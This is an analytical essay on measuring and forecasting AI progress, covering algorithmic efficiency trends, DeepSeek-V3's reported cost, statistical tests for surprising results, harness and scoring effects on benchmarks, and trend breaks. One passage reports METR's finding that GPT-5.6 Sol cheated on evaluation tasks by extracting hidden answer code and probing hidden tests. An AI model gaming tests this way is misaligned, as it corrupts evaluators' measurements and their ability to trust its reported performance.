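In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, contestants train a model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The data is fixed, and the model stays about the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Every record comes with its code and training log. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used the records to estimate how fast algorithms improve when nothing else changes.

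He found that FLOP efficiency improved about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30× in total. Changes to the network's design contributed the most. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer calculations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from doing the same calculations faster. His earlier study with colleagues implied almost exactly the same yearly rate for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but he called the match "suspiciously close". The earlier study's rate includes the switch to the Transformer, which the contest doesn't. For 2019 to 2023, which both studies cover, the earlier study predicts a gain of 2.85× and the contest implies 6.8×.

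Gundlach suspects that some important innovations are missing from the earlier study. Some of the contest's gains may also work only at one model size. The gains were slightly larger for smaller models, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has warned that some of the tricks probably won't scale up. According to Ho's essay, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas at OpenAI looked good at small scale but not at large scale.

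When Gundlach added an estimate for data, his figure for the total gain since GPT-2 rose to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. But he doubts that most of the extra tenfold gain came from better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten times or more, which wastes compute, and it didn't yet know how much text a model of that size needed. He guesses that higher-quality text alone accounts for only 2–4× if the amount of text stays the same. Better choices about how much text to use and how often to repeat it could count as either data progress or algorithmic progress, so the split between the two depends partly on definitions.

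### The falling cost of GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that the largest version of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. His program nanochat matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100 chips, which costs $73. The cost therefore fell almost 600-fold in seven years, halving about every 9 months. This is close to the 8-month figure, but it also reflects cheaper hardware.

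Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.3× |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.3× |
| All four together | 600× | 2.5× |

If this is right, training compute fell 40×, or about 1.7× a year, excluding hardware and most optimizations. Learning algorithms alone improved by less than 1.3× a year.

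Byrnes offers these numbers as one possibility that fits his general picture, and says he didn't check them in detail. The hardware figure may well be too low, because Gundlach estimates that the price of a calculation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024 alone. With 10× for hardware, the other three factors would have to multiply to 60× instead of 100×. Gundlach's figure for optimizations is similar to Byrnes's. Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672 in 2024, and after allowing for cheaper hardware and a threefold reduction in calculations, Gundlach found a little over 2× left to explain. He warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

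Byrnes estimates more broadly that learning algorithms have improved by less than 10× since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself and the correction to Chinchilla scaling. He allows 2–3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2× for those they didn't. His total works out to about 1.3× a year. He wrote the essay quickly and says he is far from an expert on training language models, but a later experiment by Patel and Han gave almost the same yearly figure for model recipes.

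He keeps optimizations separate because they have a ceiling. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit of memory. A careless first attempt may leave room for a 20× improvement, but the improvements can't continue at that rate for years. Much of the work also only prevents losses as companies connect more chips together, so counting it as software progress can count part of the growth in compute twice. (Byrnes suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does this in his own estimate.)

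The 10× estimate leaves out some of the most important advances. New techniques let models work with much longer documents, but Byrnes doesn't know how to express their value as a saving in compute. He has the same difficulty with reasoning and image handling, because no realistic amount of extra compute would have given GPT-2 those abilities.

### Two fourfold gains

Two papers might each report a fourfold reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given result. In one, a small model trained on the answers of a much larger model matches the score of an older model of the same kind. In the other, a new architecture matches the loss of a standard Transformer trained on the same text.

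The distilled model is an example of catch-up progress. Estimates of catch-up progress that include distilled models are often far above 3× a year. At the 16× a year that Scher found at a typical score level, a fourfold gain takes about six months. The result would be surprising only if it came much sooner than that, or if the larger model had not improved in the meantime. To learn whether the most capable models will improve faster, a forecaster would have to look at how the developer trained the larger model.

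The relevant rates for the architecture are those measured with data held fixed. A fourfold gain takes three years at the speedrun's rate of 1.6× a year, and more than five at Byrnes's 1.3×. If the new design replaces one only a year old, it is far ahead of the usual rate for architectures, though 4× a year would be unremarkable among the published estimates for software as a whole.

The forecaster also needs to know whether the gain grows with compute. If the new architecture's gain is 4× at both 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, she can treat it as a one-time gain. If its advantage grows as quickly as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, a gain of 4× at 10¹⁹ FLOP becomes about 24× at 10²¹. Tests on only one size of model can't show which case is true, and the gain might just as easily disappear in a larger model.

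## How to compare a new result with the usual rate

Many people had to make this comparison in January 2025. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called DeepSeek-V3 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. After it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January, the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many concluded that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

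### Amodei's calculation for DeepSeek-V3

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 roughly fit the usual rate. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling by a factor of about 4 a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was not quite as good, and he estimated that a developer could have matched it with about half of Sonnet's budget. He multiplied the two factors, 4 and 2, and concluded that V3 would be "on trend" if it cost an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier.

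Amodei's eightfold saving is a calculation of what to expect, not a measurement. He gave Sonnet's actual cost only as "a few $10M's". DeepSeek's reported figure is a 3.6× saving if Sonnet cost $20 million and a 9× saving if it cost $50 million. For the saving to be eightfold, Sonnet must have cost about $45 million. Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best, but readers outside Anthropic can't check this.

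He also rounded the time up to a year. By his dates, DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. At 4× a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Multiplying by the factor of 2 for quality gives an expected saving of 4.5× to 6.3×, so an 8× saving would have been slightly ahead of his trend.

The choice of rate matters more. In the table, only the yearly rate changes, while the gap stays at one year and the factor stays at 2.

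| Usual rate | Expected saving after one year | An eightfold saving is |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× a year | 5.7× | 4 months early |
| 4× a year | 8× | on time |
| 10× a year | 20× | about 5 months late |

The 2.8× comes from the 8-month halving time that researchers had published earlier in 2024, and the 10× is the best guess in Ho's 2026 Epoch AI essay. The same saving is therefore ahead of one published trend and behind another. DeepSeek was also catching up with a level that other companies had already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives catch-up rates of 16× to 60× a year. At those rates, the expected saving would have been 32× to 120×, and V3 would look slow.

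The factor of 2 is also a judgement. Amodei thought it generous to DeepSeek, because Sonnet remained much better at some tasks, such as real-world coding. He admitted that a single factor is a crude average, because the gap between the two models varies widely from task to task. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the expected saving at his rate would have been only 4×, and an 8× saving would have come six months early.

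### What the reported cost left out

DeepSeek (2024) calculated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went into pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen testified to a US House committee that there were hundreds of these experiments. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported that DeepSeek had not rented the servers.

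DeepSeek's total spending was far higher. Amodei cited reports that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the largest American AI companies had.

Anyone who compares $5.6 million with the billions that an American company spends in total is comparing one training run with a whole research programme. Leaving out research costs affects Amodei's calculation much less, because his figure for Sonnet is also the cost of training one model. It is reasonable to leave research out of both figures when estimating software progress.

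Distillation is harder to dismiss as a reason for V3's low cost. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and its cost table has no separate entry for that model. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had used the outputs of Western models. To the extent that V3 learned from stronger models, its low cost reflects catch-up progress.

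The reported computing time is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The formulas give about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This checks only the computing time, since the formulas don't predict how well the model performs.

### Who did the calculation, and what the 4× includes

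Amodei had an interest in the answer because his company competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If DeepSeek had found a way to build leading models with very little computing power, the controls would have looked pointless. He also chose the rate, the quality factor and the comparison model after seeing the result, and he did not disclose the one number that would settle the question.

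Amodei may still be right, and two researchers at the policy institute RAND reached a similar view about a week later. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes the efficiency gains as part of a predictable trend, which combines the 8-month halving time with hardware that gives twice the performance for the same money every two years. Together these make 2.8 × 1.4, or 4.0× a year, the same as Amodei's rate. But the researchers also wrote to support export controls, and they didn't calculate what V3 should have cost.

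One way to reach 4× a year, as RAND's arithmetic shows, is to count better hardware along with better software. Amodei's essay appears to do this too, since it lists new generations of hardware among the things that lower costs. Counting hardware is fair if the comparison is of dollar costs and the two models were trained on different generations of chips. But if Anthropic trained Sonnet on chips as good as DeepSeek's, hardware explains little of the saving, and the rate for software alone is the better comparison.

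Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice because of the same overlap between hardware and software. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he imagines that Anthropic buys more chips and the share of time its chips are busy drops from 60% to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5× gain from better algorithms, although the company just has more chips and uses them as well as before. In Byrnes's other example, a new chip can handle less precise numbers, engineers adapt the training method to them, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. Although the engineers did real work, anyone who tracks hardware will already have counted this gain as a better chip.

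Mistaking a combined rate of hardware and software progress for a software rate leads to an overestimate when a forecaster multiplies it by the growth in compute. Suppose that each year spending doubles, chips give 1.4 times as much performance per dollar, and software improves 2.8×. Compute then grows 2.8× a year, and effective compute grows about 8×. The combined rate of hardware and software progress is about 4×, so a forecaster who multiplies the growth in compute by that rate counts the hardware gain twice and gets about 11×.

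Byrnes suspected double-counting because 4× a year compounds to about 16,000× over the seven years that Amodei had worked on such models. A reader replied that Amodei had only claimed 4× for the present. Byrnes thought Amodei's essay still implied at least 3,000×, since it mentions occasional gains of 10× and three of those multiply to 1,000×. Ho's essay raises the same difficulty for its own best guess of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, but their algorithms don't look that different.

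Gundlach's figure of 1.6× a year, with data and model size held fixed, compounds to only 27× over seven years. Most of Amodei's rate would then have to come from better data, post-training or hardware. Byrnes is unsure what Amodei meant, but if Byrnes is right about the double-counting, the usual rate for software is below 4× a year and V3's saving looks more impressive than Amodei thought.

### Measuring the distance from the trend

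An eightfold saving is 1.4 times what one rate predicts and 0.4 times what another predicts. To know whether either difference is large, a forecaster has to compare it with how far results usually fall from the trend. It is easiest to do this with logarithms, because efficiency gains multiply. On a log scale, a result four times too good and one four times too poor are equally far from the expected value. The distance in standard deviations is

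z = (log G − T × log r) / √(T²a² + s² + m²)

G is the observed gain, T is the number of years since the method it is compared with, and r is the usual yearly rate. The top line is the observed gain minus the expected gain. Below it are three sources of uncertainty, each expressed as a standard deviation on the log scale:

- a is the uncertainty about the average yearly rate. An error in the rate compounds every year, which is why it is multiplied by T.
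- s is the scatter, or how much single results vary around the average.
- m is the error in measuring this particular result.

Adding the squares assumes that the three errors are independent. In base-10 logarithms, a factor of ten is 1 and a factor of two is about 0.30.

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for some score by a factor of 40, compared with the best method of a year ago. The base-10 logarithm of 40 is 1.60, which is 0.60 above the logarithm of Ho's best guess, 10× a year. His 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×, or 0.70 on either side of the best guess in logarithms. In a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so one standard deviation is 0.55, and the new result is 1.1 standard deviations above the average. A result at least that high has a probability of about one in seven, so a forecaster who accepts Ho's numbers has little reason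 to be surprised.

At 2.8× a year, the expected gain has a logarithm of 0.45, and the result is 1.15 above it. The 95% interval for this rate runs from a halving time of about 5 months to one of about 14, or from 5.3× to 1.8× a year. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so one standard deviation is about 0.12 on the log scale, and the result is 9.7 standard deviations above the expected gain. Taken literally, this means a gain this large would be very unlikely to appear even if a new paper came out every second for the lifetime of the universe.

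That conclusion is a common mistake. The interval from 1.8× to 5.3× describes the average rate over many years and models, and it leaves out how much single results vary. A researcher who measures thousands of adults can know their average height to within a millimetre, but the next adult she meets may be ten centimetres taller than average.

A prediction interval is the range in which the next single result should fall. It combines the uncertainty of the average with the scatter of individual results, so it is always wider than the confidence interval of the average. More data doesn't narrow it much. If 36 independent results each vary by a factor of two, their average is uncertain by only 12%, but the 37th result will still vary by a factor of two.

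Nobody has published a good figure for the scatter of yearly efficiency gains, so a factor of two is an assumption here, meaning that about two thirds of results lie between half and twice the expected gain. The 95% range for next year's result then widens from 1.8–5.3× to 0.7–12×, where a gain below 1× means the new method is worse than the old one. A gain of 40× is still outside this range, at 3.6 standard deviations above the expected gain.

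| Usual rate | Uncertainty included | Distance of a 40× gain | Chance of a gain at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | Average rate | 1.1 | 1 in 7 |
| 2.8× a year | Average rate | 9.7 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| 2.8× a year | Average rate and scatter | 3.6 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2.8× a year | Average rate, scatter and a measurement error of a factor of two | 2.6 | 1 in 200 |

Ho's interval is also for an average rate. Adding the same scatter to it reduces the distance only from 1.1 to 1.0, because his uncertainty about the average is already large.

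The last column of the table depends on the far tails of the normal distribution, where it is least trustworthy. Amodei says companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and once in a while about 10×. That distribution has more very large gains than a normal curve allows, even on a log scale. The speedrunning and machine learning study described earlier found that 95% of record improvements at a given stage of a benchmark span a factor of 54. If efficiency gains varied as much, the scatter would be a factor of about 2.8, and the 40× result would be 2.5 standard deviations from the centre before allowing for measurement error. The result would still deserve attention, but a forecaster should not take a figure like one in 5,000 literally.

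By this formula, DeepSeek-V3 looks ordinary. If results typically scatter around the trend by a factor of two, an eightfold saving is 0.5 standard deviations above a trend of 2.8× a year and 0.6 below a trend of 10× a year. So Amodei's conclusion doesn't depend much on his choice of 4×, provided Sonnet is the right model for the comparison.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) instead compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released about five months earlier. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, on chips that were at least as good. Llama performed no better than V3. Over five months, the expected gain is about 1.5× at the slower rate and 2.6× at the faster one. The result is 2.8 standard deviations above the slower trend and 1.7 above the faster one.

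This comparison is useful because both companies published their computing time. But some developers are much more efficient than others, so part of the elevenfold gap may exist because Meta used far more compute than the best methods of mid-2024 required. A usual rate measured at the frontier predicts the gap between one leading method and the next, so a forecaster who starts from an inefficient model will mistake its inefficiency for a jump in progress. Sonnet may be the better starting point, but its training compute is not public.

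### One model, two harnesses

Measurement error can be much larger than a factor of two, especially when the test conditions change along with the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one set of runs and 99.9% in another. Both sets used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees at each step.

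The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

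| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no extra reasoning than with a little, which shows that scores can vary unevenly with the settings.

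According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so 37 of the 92 points between the two figures came from changing the harness. The remaining 55 points are still a very large difference between two models from one company, and ARC Prize called Astra a step change.

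Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had shown that changing the settings alone could produce an apparent jump. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record of play became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

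If OpenAI had made this change on the day it released a new model, outsiders would have seen a threefold improvement and credited the model. OpenAI had an obvious reason to prefer the harness that gave higher scores, but its preference was also reasonable, since its customers use the models with these settings turned on. A forecaster who wants to know what Astra can do should look at the higher score. To place Astra on a trend, she needs scores for the older models from the same harness, and for most of them those will be available only from the Standard harness.

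### One set of runs, three scores

The same runs can also give very different results depending on how the evaluator scores them. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

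METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and its tasks are too short to measure the highest one reliably.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months, or 32 months at the older rate of doubling every seven. The scoring rule therefore almost entirely determined whether Sol was on trend or far ahead of it.

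METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to interpret a bad measurement, but it means the conclusion isn't further evidence for the trend.

Even when cheating isn't a problem, the intervals are so wide that "on trend" is a modest claim. METR used the phrase for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That interval spans a little over two doublings, or about nine months of progress at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower. The result fits METR's trend, but it would also fit a trend several months ahead or behind.

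### Flawed tests and leaked answers

A benchmark can also mislead even when the harness and the scoring rule stay the same. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, each of which a model solves by writing a code change that passes hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, which looked like a slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which one of the company's older models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the problem hadn't asked for. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved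 everything else would score about 84%, so part of the slowdown may have come from this limit.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The model had apparently seen information about the answers in training, because the problems come from public code that many developers use to train models. In one case, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added the option the hidden tests required. OpenAI also tested models from Anthropic and Google, and every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

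Bad tests lower scores, while leaked answers raise them by an amount that can differ from one model to the next. A jump on this benchmark, which OpenAI has stopped reporting, might mean that a new model writes better software or only that its training data contained more of the answers.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as flawed, although it had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems contained errors. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness and gave models more room to work, and scores rose significantly. It then retested important older models and removed the results from the old setup from its default graph. Otherwise, the trend line would have bent upwards in February because of the change in setup.

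Passing the automatic tests doesn't guarantee that a fix is good. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain the software behind 95 of the problems to review fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass.

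Most of this jump probably remains after the correction. Even on the assumption least favourable to the models, that the early score came entirely from sound tasks and the later models passed every broken task, the share of sound tasks solved rose from about 33% to about 72%. Leaked answers could explain some of the remaining gain. OpenAI had found them less common in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

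### How striking results reach the forecaster

The probabilities so far apply to a result the forecaster chose to look at before knowing what it was, but most people hear about a result because it is striking. Suppose 50 research groups each publish a result this year, and each result has a 2% chance of looking like a large jump when nothing unusual is happening. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so at least one such jump appears 64% of the time. A reader who sees only the paper reporting that jump will think a 2% event has happened.

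The correction is to calculate the probability that the best of all the results would be this good. After allowing for scatter and measurement error, the 40× gain was 2.6 standard deviations above the slower trend, which gave it a probability of about one in 200. If it was the most impressive of 50 independent results, the chance that at least one would be that far above the trend is about 21%. Without the allowance for measurement error, the gain was 3.6 standard deviations above the trend, and the chance among 50 results is only about 1%. So selection can explain a moderately surprising result much more easily than an extreme one.

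AI results are rarely independent, though. A strong new model may set records on twenty benchmarks in the same week, and those records are closer to one observation than to twenty. If results always rose and fell together, the chance of seeing a jump among 50 of them would be the same 2% as for a single result. Records would then come rarely but in large groups, and a forecaster who treated each one as a separate surprise would overreact badly.

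Selection can also happen inside a single announcement. Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six scores on the Provider Adapter harness, but the other five were between 96.7% and 98.6%, so quoting the best one made little difference. On the Standard harness, the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so quoting the best one makes a big difference unless the older models also get credit for their best setting. A company can also choose which benchmarks to mention, and a critic can choose which older model to compare against, as the choice between Sonnet and Llama shows.

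The most impressive result in a large group has usually been inflated by measurement error. Suppose a forecaster accepts a usual rate of 2.8×, with real gains scattered around it by a factor of two and measurement error of the same size. If she hears about a 40× gain, measurement error probably accounts for about half of its distance from the usual rate on a log scale, and her best estimate of the real gain is only about 12×. The same correction applies even to a result that nobody selected, as long as she trusts these figures for the usual rate and the errors.

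She can improve the estimate by waiting for somebody else to repeat the measurement, ideally testing the old and new methods in the same harness. Nobody chose to report the second measurement for being high, so any luck in the first doesn't carry over to it. If it also comes out near 40×, measurement error is a much less likely explanation. A real gain may still be the best of 50 attempts, so she also needs to know how many other results she would have noticed if they had been just as good. It helps to write down the benchmarks, comparison models and expected gains before the year begins.

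## Telling a single jump from a change in the rate

Sometimes a new model is far above the trend, the measurement is sound, and nobody picked the result out of a long list. The forecaster then has to work out what the result implies for later models.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models on the company's own index. Those models had been gaining 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months early. Later models might fall back to the old line. They might stay 5.8 points above it and rise at the old rate, in which case Anthropic would have gained five months once. Or each release might be further above the line than the last because the rate itself had gone up. A lasting change in the rate is called a trend break.

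A single jump and a change in the rate lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that on the day of the announcement, a milestone was 34 points above the old trend line, or 30 months away at the old rate. A single lasting jump of 5.8 points shortens the wait to 25 months. If the rate also doubles after the jump, the wait is only 12 months.

### How Epoch AI looks for a trend break

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark scale described earlier, has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

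To test for a break, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. The researchers then fitted two straight lines that meet at a date T:

ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here t is time, and the last term is zero until T. The slope is b before T and b + c after it. They tried 5,000 values of T and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024.

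A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more quantities to adjust. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each extra quantity. Two common scores, both better when lower, are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of fitted quantities. The straight line has two of these and the bent line has four, since it adds a second slope and a date. The bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. With 17 points, this means that it removed about two fifths of the squared error.

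Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend. A forecaster who gave a bend a 50% chance should raise that to 85%, and one who started at 20% should end at 59%. This is moderate evidence, and it may be a little weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI searched thousands of dates for the one that best fit the bent line. Counting the date as one extra parameter probably doesn't fully correct for that search.

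The size and date of the change are also uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

### When a jump and a faster rate come together

In a later analysis of scores up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the earlier non-reasoning models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The record score rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, and has risen 14 points a year among reasoning models since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

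Because the two lines don't have to meet, this fit can show a jump as well as a change of slope. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. So reasoning models seem to have brought both a single jump and a faster rate.

This may also explain why the earlier analysis put the break in April, five months before the first reasoning models. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so the steeper line has to start early enough to reach the higher scores. If we extend the two separate lines backwards, they cross in February 2024.

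But progress also sped up among non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best score was 126.5, from Claude 3 Opus. Over the following year, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The change in rate therefore looks large partly because it followed an unusually slow year, and reasoning can't fully explain it.

### Testing the break on other measures

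Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a stricter test to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

To build the mathematics index, the researchers assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

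P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. Fitting all the answers together gives each model a single ability score, even if different models took different tests.

The researchers then compared eight ways of drawing a trend, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one bend, and several curves that steepen continuously. One of these curves, the hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date. In a walk-forward test, they fitted each trend to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This resembles real forecasting because no trend is fitted to the results it has to predict.

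On three of the four measures, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves did almost as well, and they imply that progress will keep getting faster rather than continue at its new speed. The data are not precise enough to rule out either pattern.

The researchers also checked whether companies had merely released models more often. More frequent releases can look like faster progress if each release counts as a separate point, so they repeated the analysis with a value for every day. Their main conclusions did not change.

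WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. However, the data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers. These tasks suit reinforcement learning, which developers were using much more heavily by then. Forecasters have much less reason to assume that AI progress also sped up on work that is hard to check, such as managing a project.

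### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws.

Anthropic measured the jump with the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so outsiders can't recompute it, and its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public index. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic changed the names in that section to keep readers from confusing the two indexes.

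To see how much faster its models were improving, Anthropic compared the slopes before and after a chosen model:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the ratio, from just below 2 to far above it. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that compresses two years of progress into one.

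The gap of 5.8 points comes from a simpler calculation that Anthropic published with its next model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year, and measured how far later models were from that line. Leaving Mythos Preview out of the fit prevents its own score from affecting the line it is compared with.

How far the model looks from the trend also depends on whose trend it is compared with. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that Mythos Preview was not far off the ECI trend, citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam said he had used Claude to convert the score to the public scale, so his graph is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, about two points below the trend line for the best models from all companies. If a point represents the same improvement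 on both indexes, a model eight points better than Opus 4.6 would have scored about 163. In early April, the industry's trend line was at about 159.5, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval was about 164. Mythos Preview could therefore be a large jump for Anthropic but only a moderately good result for the industry.

### How one model can produce a steep line

An example shows why the slope ratios are so much more dramatic than the 5.8-point gap. Suppose a company releases a model every three months. The first eight lie exactly on a line that rises 13.6 points a year, and the ninth is 5.8 points above it.

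A single line fitted to all nine models is only slightly steeper than the old line. The change in slope is the ninth model's height above the old line, times its distance in years from the average date, divided by the sum of all nine models' squared distances from that date. That is 5.8 × 1 / 3.75, or about 1.5 points a year, which raises the slope by 11%, from 13.6 to 15.1.

The results are very different for two lines that meet at one of the later models:

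| Lines meet at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth model | 12.8 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Seventh model | 13.1 | 24.1 | 1.8 |
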